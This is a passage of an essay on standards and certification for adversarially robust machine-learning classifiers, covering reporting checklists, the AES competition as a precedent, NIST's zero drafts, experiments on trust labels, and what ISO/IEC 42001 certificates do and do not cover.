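Reporting rules could reach researchers through journals and conferences. The closest precedent is CONSORT, a 1996 checklist of what a clinical trial report should contain. A 2012 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that journals endorsing the checklist published more complete reports than others, though many details were still missing. In 2019, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a checklist and a policy encouraging authors to share code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from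 about half to about three quarters in a year, but sharing was already becoming more common, so the policy may not have caused all of the increase.

No comparable study exists for robustness standards. Only half of the 88 security papers came with public code, so there is room for improvement. Bunzel adds that papers on robust models almost never report how accurate an ordinary model would be on the same task. If a robust model scores 84%, a reader can't tell whether robustness lowered accuracy by two points or ten. Reporting the ordinary model's accuracy would take very little extra work, and a conference could require it. Checklists for attacks need more care, because researchers have treated earlier ones as proof that a defence worked.

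### How open attack produced AES

The US government has used public attack to choose a security standard before. In January 1997, NIST announced that it would replace the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher whose keys had become short enough for computers to guess. A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The competition for its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), had five steps:

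1. **Rules.** In September 1997, NIST called for ciphers that worked on 128-bit blocks of data with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Designers had to publish every detail and let anyone use the winning cipher free of charge.
2. **Entries.** NIST accepted 15 candidates in August 1998, and cryptographers around the world began to attack them. They broke one, MAGENTA, at the conference where its designers presented it.
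3. **Finalists.** After a year of attacks, speed tests and public comments, NIST kept five.
4. **Choice.** Following another round of attacks and a third conference, NIST chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, in October 2000.
5. **Standard.** NIST published it as a federal standard in November 2001.

The cipher has lasted. The best-known attack on its full version with the shortest key, from 2011, is about four times faster than trying every key, but it would still take far longer than the age of the universe. When NIST reissued the standard in 2023, it made only editorial changes.

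Open attack worked well partly because each team had a reason to break its rivals' ciphers. Everyone also agreed that a break meant any method of finding the key faster than trying every possible key, so an attack could eliminate a candidate years before the attack became practical. Rijndael also had a margin of safety, since it scrambles data in ten repeated rounds with its shortest key and attackers during the competition got through no more than seven.

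Machine learning lacks most of these conditions. The most robust CIFAR-10 model fails on a quarter of the photographs, so a contest that eliminated every broken entry would have no winner. A cipher protects any data equally well, but a model trained on photographs of cats and ships is useless for X-rays. The contest would therefore have to choose a training method rather than a model, and a method that worked on photographs might not work on X-rays. A cipher's designers can also make it safer by adding rounds, with a small loss of speed, whereas Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a robust classifier would need a billion times more computation.

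A contest for attacks would suit machine learning better than a contest for defences, because anyone can check whether an attack has fooled a model within the permitted limit. The winner would be the set of attacks that lowered the scores of many different models the most for a given amount of computation. Croce and colleagues already promise to replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation. A standards body could hold such a contest every year and add the winner to its official test.

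### Could a standard come too early?

An early standard could require a test method before researchers know whether it works. Suppose a committee in 2019 had required 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and accepted developers' own attacks as evidence. Of 25 models that Croce and Hein retested under the usual 3% limit, 14 would have passed on their developers' figures, but only five of those reached 50% under AutoAttack. Nine certificates would have been shown to be wrong within a year, and their holders would have had a good reason to oppose a stricter test.

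Even experts need time to find a weakness. SIKE, a candidate in NIST's later competition for encryption that quantum computers can't break, was under public scrutiny from 2017, but it wasn't broken until 2022. The two researchers' attack took about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE would still have appeared secure if NIST had chosen a winner as quickly as it did for AES.

Research practices can become fixed even without formal standards. Researchers have used the 8/255 limit on pixel changes for years without any committee telling them to, although changes within that limit sometimes alter what a picture shows. They have a reason to keep it, because scores under a new limit couldn't be compared with the old ones.

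One reply to the objection is to set review dates. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, which is often enough for a cipher that attacks barely weaken but too slow for a set of attacks. Within about a year, researchers had a program that beat AutoAttack on many models, and Talluri reports that another attack has beaten it on 16 of 20. The list of attacks should therefore be kept in a separate collection that experts can update quickly, as Tamponi and colleagues propose.

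Another response is for a standard to name goals instead of techniques, so that it still works when someone invents a better defence. But a goal needs a test, and the tests are still immature. Without a test, the goal becomes a general duty to withstand attacks, like the one in ETSI's baseline.

### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to involve researchers before a committee starts work. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are thorough proposals for standards. NIST picks a topic from public suggestions, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft and revises it, then submits it to a standards organisation, whose members can still change it. Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that people kept asking NIST for both faster standards and a wider range of experts, which are hard to combine.

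Contributing to a NIST zero draft is much easier than joining JTC 21. A researcher can email a list of bullet points or speak at a listening session, and NIST may acknowledge significant contributions in the final document. That gives an academic something to show for the work, which an ordinary standard doesn't. But a researcher who comments only on the zero draft won't be there when the standards organisation decides what to keep.

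The results so far are modest:

| Topic | Outline open for comments until | Progress by 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of models and datasets | 17 October 2025 | First full draft published in July |
| Testing and evaluation | 12 September 2025 | Still an outline |

The documentation draft, "Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation", lists what developers should or could tell the public about a model or dataset. It is the project's first document, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a final version to a standards organisation. After 16 months the project had one full draft and no standard. That is quick compared with the European committee, but too little to show that the approach works.

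Zero drafts don't remove the danger of standardising too early, and could increase it by speeding up the process. NIST seems to be aware of this. It asks for topics that are "mature enough for standardization", and its testing draft will give organisations a general framework without focusing on particular methods. Robustness isn't among the other topics NIST has listed for possible later drafts. A permanent list of attacks wouldn't be mature enough, but a template for reporting robustness tests would be, because researchers already largely agree on what a report should contain.

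## Would standards make users trust these systems, and should they?

Hospitals and patients won't read a robustness standard, but they may see a label or certificate based on one. People say standards would make them trust AI more, and in some experiments labels do raise trust. Whether this higher trust is good depends on which models get the labels.

### Trust and justified trust

Automation researchers treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, as *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) explains. A radiologist may distrust an X-ray classifier in general and still accept its answers on a busy night. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that designers should aim for justified trust rather than maximum trust, and warns that reliance can grow faster than the evidence for it. After 200 good answers on ordinary X-rays, the radiologist may stop checking, even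 though those cases reveal little about how the classifier handles an altered X-ray.

A useful label therefore has to raise reliance on sound models and lower it on unsound ones. Suppose 100 X-ray models are on sale, 50 robust and 50 fragile. Hospitals can't tell them apart and buy half of each kind. Once there is a label, they buy 80% of the labelled models and 20% of the others. A strict certifier gives the label to 45 robust models and 5 fragile ones, while a lax certifier gives it to all 50 robust models and 40 fragile ones. With these invented figures, hospitals buy:

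| | Robust models | Fragile models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Strict label | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Lax label | 40 | 34 | 74 |

The lax label increases sales by almost half, so it would look like the better of the two in a study that measured only trust. But it also increases the number of fragile models in hospitals by nine, compared with having no label.

### What people say

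The largest recent survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), found that only 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI systems. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and began in November 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*.

The researchers then offered eight endings to the sentence "I would be more willing to trust an AI system if…". The ending "it adheres to international AI standards" drew 83% agreement, while "it is assured by an independent third party" drew 74%, the lowest of the eight. Both figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed.

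This is weak evidence that standards in particular would raise trust. The other seven endings all scored between 82% and 86%, which suggests that people welcomed almost any reassurance. None of the eight was a made-up assurance that could test for this, in the way that Grosse and colleagues used a fake attack to catch respondents who react to anything technical. 83% of the respondents didn't know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so few of them can have had an actual standard in mind.

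### What labels do in experiments

Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, ran an early experiment with 302 people in Switzerland. Each participant rated their trust in two imaginary AI systems from 0 to 100, one for a minor task such as recommending music and one for a serious task such as medical diagnosis. They then learned that both systems had earned a certification label and rated them again. Trust and willingness to use the systems rose for both kinds of task. But the same people gave both ratings, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

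The label was an existing one, the Digital Trust Label, which has 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In separate interviews with 12 people, one wanted a criterion for how often the AI is right, such as 99% of the time instead of 80%, and another dismissed the criteria as "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". The word "reliability" could easily mislead a patient, because Scharowski et al.'s example of a reliability criterion is about keeping the service running, not giving correct answers.

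De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments in which different people saw an imaginary AI system with or without a label. In the first two, the system screened job applications. The table gives the average increase, on scales from 1 to 7, for people who saw a label:

| Experiment | Label | Trust in the AI's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
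| 1 (128 people) | Simple | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 2 (232 people) | Simple | 2.06 | 2.21 |
| 2 (232 people) | With seven principles listed | 2.63 | 2.46 |
| 3 (846 people) | With seven principles listed | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The third experiment is the best guide because its participants were chosen to represent the UK population. The researchers recruited participants for the other experiments through social media and direct messages, and most of them lived in Germany. The effect was much smaller in the third experiment but still clear, and it didn't differ significantly between serious and minor tasks.

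Seeing a labelled system also made people trust an unlabelled one less. This distrust is useful if unlabelled models are worse, but unfair to a small company that has a robust model and can't afford an audit. The effect may be weaker in real life, because de Almeida and colleagues told participants that the second system had no label, which advertisements don't do.

Other researchers have found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, though trust rose among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted verification, meaning a mathematical proof about the system, but they understood the seals for it least.

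*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to let a financial adviser invest. One group got a human adviser. The other three got an AI adviser with either no quality assurance, a certificate or a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. Average trust in the AI adviser was 3.16 out of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with a certificate and 3.04 with a proof. The average investment rose from about €51,700 with no assurance to €54,500 with a certificate and €56,000 with a proof, but differences that small could easily be chance.

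The participants then learned how the investment had done over five years. Those who heard of a gain of 10% a year trusted the adviser more than those who heard of a loss of 3% a year, by 1.25 standard deviations, although they were told that market conditions were partly responsible. People responded to this single result, which depends partly on luck, even though a proof that covers every possible customer is much better evidence about an adviser.

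*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) suggests that the findings may conflict because labels work best for systems people trust moderately and do little for those they already trust or deeply distrust. What participants were told about certification may matter too. Tausch and colleagues told them that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues, in their third experiment, told them that a panel of experts had checked the system against European criteria. If explaining a certificate's limits removes most of its effect on trust, that effect probably came from people misunderstanding the certificate. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so nobody can yet separate these explanations.

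The wording of a label can also mislead. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for car AI that used one word or the other. "Trustworthy" didn't significantly change their judgements of particular driving situations, but it made them more inclined to see the AI as benevolent. A label for an X-ray classifier would be better if it named the test the classifier passed.

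None of these participants could find out whether the AI deserved its label. A newer experiment, *Certified But Imperfect*, let people use the system. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where some of the team work, reports that certificates raised people's expectations beyond what certification can guarantee. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the 644 participants used an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Before using it, those with a certified system trusted it more (3.53 against 3.19) and were less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how reliable it had been, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified. But certification also helped people with an unreliable system to accept its advice when it was correct.

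Experience can correct a misleading label, but only if users see the errors. A radiologist would soon notice a classifier that keeps flagging healthy patients. A backdoor, or a weakness that nobody has attacked yet, wouldn't show up in daily use.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The main AI certificate that companies can get today is for ISO/IEC 42001. The Estonian standards body, EVS, describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems (EVS, *ISO/IEC 42001*). To get certified, a company decides which activities to include, writes an AI policy, assesses its systems' risks and their effects on people, and chooses measures to deal with them. It then audits its own work and corrects the faults it finds. An outside certifier checks all this and normally issues a three-year certificate, with yearly visits. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets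 requirements for the certifiers (ISO, 2025).

The company that makes the X-ray classifier could satisfy an auditor by showing that it measured 45% accuracy under attack, that a manager accepted the risk, and that it will review the decision in a year. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require any particular level of robustness, so a certified company can sell a fragile model. EN 18286, the European quality-management standard, does not set a level either.

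A buyer could easily mistake ISO/IEC 42001 certification for evidence that a product has been tested against attacks. In *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, the certifier Bureau Veritas correctly describes the certificate as verifying that an organisation has effective processes. But on its Middle East website, the company lists "robust testing against misuse and adversarial inputs" among the safeguards that certification puts into practice, and promises fewer incidents. A hospital reading this might conclude that someone had attacked the product and that it had withstood the attack.

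The certificate may not cover the product. The software company Aguardic cites MasterControl, which earned its certificate in July 2025 and launched an AI tool in January 2026. MasterControl's technology chief said the company had built the tool's platform "in alignment with" the standard, which is not the same as being certified. A careful buyer would ask to see the certificate's scope.

AI CERTs, a training company, names Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Anthropic among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but there doesn't seem to be a public total. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard, but has no line for ISO/IEC 42001.

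No good direct evidence shows whether buyers understand the certificate. The closest comparison is a 1999 study of online shopping that Tausch and colleagues describe. Customers took a seal called WebTrust as a sign of better products, but it covered the shop's business and security practices. Hospital purchasing staff may be more careful than shoppers, though they face a harder question.

Even a mathematical certificate for the model itself can mislead. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) points out that certified robustness doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If an attacker alters a pneumonia patient's X-ray so that the classifier labels it "normal", a program may still correctly prove that small further changes won't alter that label.

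Better product certificates may take a while. Fresz et al., who summarise studies of practitioners, expect certifiers to mainly examine how companies build AI. An expert group convened by the Responsible AI Institute wants certification to go beyond the management system, but says clear standards for certifying AI systems are still being developed (*Global group of experts advises on concrete steps*).

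### Security labels on connected devices

Singapore has a more informative kind of label. In October 2020, its Cyber Security Agency launched a scheme for connected products such as routers and cameras, with four levels:

1. The device has basic protection, such as no shared default password, and gets security updates.
2. The maker also follows secure practices while developing it.
3. An approved laboratory also analyses its software for known weaknesses.
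4. The laboratory also tries to break into it.

The level on the label shows shoppers roughly how thoroughly the device was tested. A similar label for X-ray classifiers could reserve the top level for models that an outside team had attacked for a set number of days. The label would need a date and a version number, like any certificate for a model.

There is some evidence that security labels on devices influence buyers. In a British experiment published in 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary internet-connected products. People were more likely to choose one with a security label, and were willing to pay more for it. They weren't spending their own money, so the effect in shops may be smaller.

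The effect on makers is harder to measure. Since 2021, Singapore has required home routers to meet the label's lowest level, so makers had to improve any that fell short, whatever shoppers wanted. Finland and Germany recognise Singapore's labels, which gives makers another reason to apply. Neither fact shows that a purely voluntary label makes products more secure, and little public evidence shows whether attackers break into labelled devices less often.

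### Complacency and minimal compliance

A label can do harm even when the labelled model is better than the one it replaces. Suppose an unlabelled classifier misses 5% of pneumonia cases and a radiologist catches 80% of those misses, so the hospital overlooks 1% of cases. The hospital then buys a labelled classifier that misses 3%, but the radiologist trusts the label and catches only 40% of the misses. The hospital now overlooks 1.8% of cases. The new classifier would have to miss no more than about 1.7% of cases to leave patients no worse off. These figures are invented, and the drop in vigilance that OwnYourAI reports was much smaller.

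Companies may also do only what it takes to get the label, for example by training a classifier against just the attack used in the official test. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, warn that competition may tempt developers to misrepresent performance or overstate their commitments, and that outsiders' limited access makes this easier.

Weak labels can even attract the worst sellers, because those sellers gain the most from looking respectable. Benjamin Edelman found this in a 2011 study of website privacy seals. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements had a little value, so the problem was lax checking rather than seals themselves.

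Defenders of certification reply that liability, retesting and the threat of losing the certificate keep companies honest. *How are providers tested, audited and certified*, from AVPA, the trade association for online age checks, describes one such scheme, in which companies must renew their certificates, certifiers investigate complaints and can withdraw a certificate, and anyone can look up certified companies in a public register. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) adds that leading AI companies already produce much of the evidence a certifier would need, such as red-teaming results. But it concedes that certification can't change what companies do without regulation and demand from buyers.

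Certifiers can be held liable for negligence, but it can take years. The French company PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland was approving its quality system. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. French authorities stopped the sales in 2010, but a Paris appeal court did not rule that the certifier had been negligent until 2021. Since the scandal, the EU has required certifiers of medical devices to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The rule also covers the maker of the X-ray classifier if an outside body has to certify the classifier. Such visits would catch a company that faked its records, but not one that honestly recorded a weak test.

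Retesting helps only if it keeps up with updates to the model. If a company updates its classifier every month and the certifier tests it once a year, hospitals spend about 11 months of the year using versions that nobody outside the company has tested. In another study that OwnYourAI summarises, experts and lay people agreed that high-risk AI needs frequent verification and real-world testing. To keep the work manageable, a certifier could run a short test after minor updates and the full attack only after major ones.

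It also matters who pays the certifier. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues had a central fund pay randomly assigned auditors instead, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI certification scheme could copy this fairly easily by collecting fees from all developers and assigning the testers itself.

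Withdrawing a certificate protects patients only if hospitals hear about it. A public register should list the exact version of each certified model, and when a version's certificate ends, the certifier should tell every hospital that uses it. Each hospital also needs a plan for working without the classifier, such as having a radiologist read every X-ray unaided until the company supplies a version that passes.
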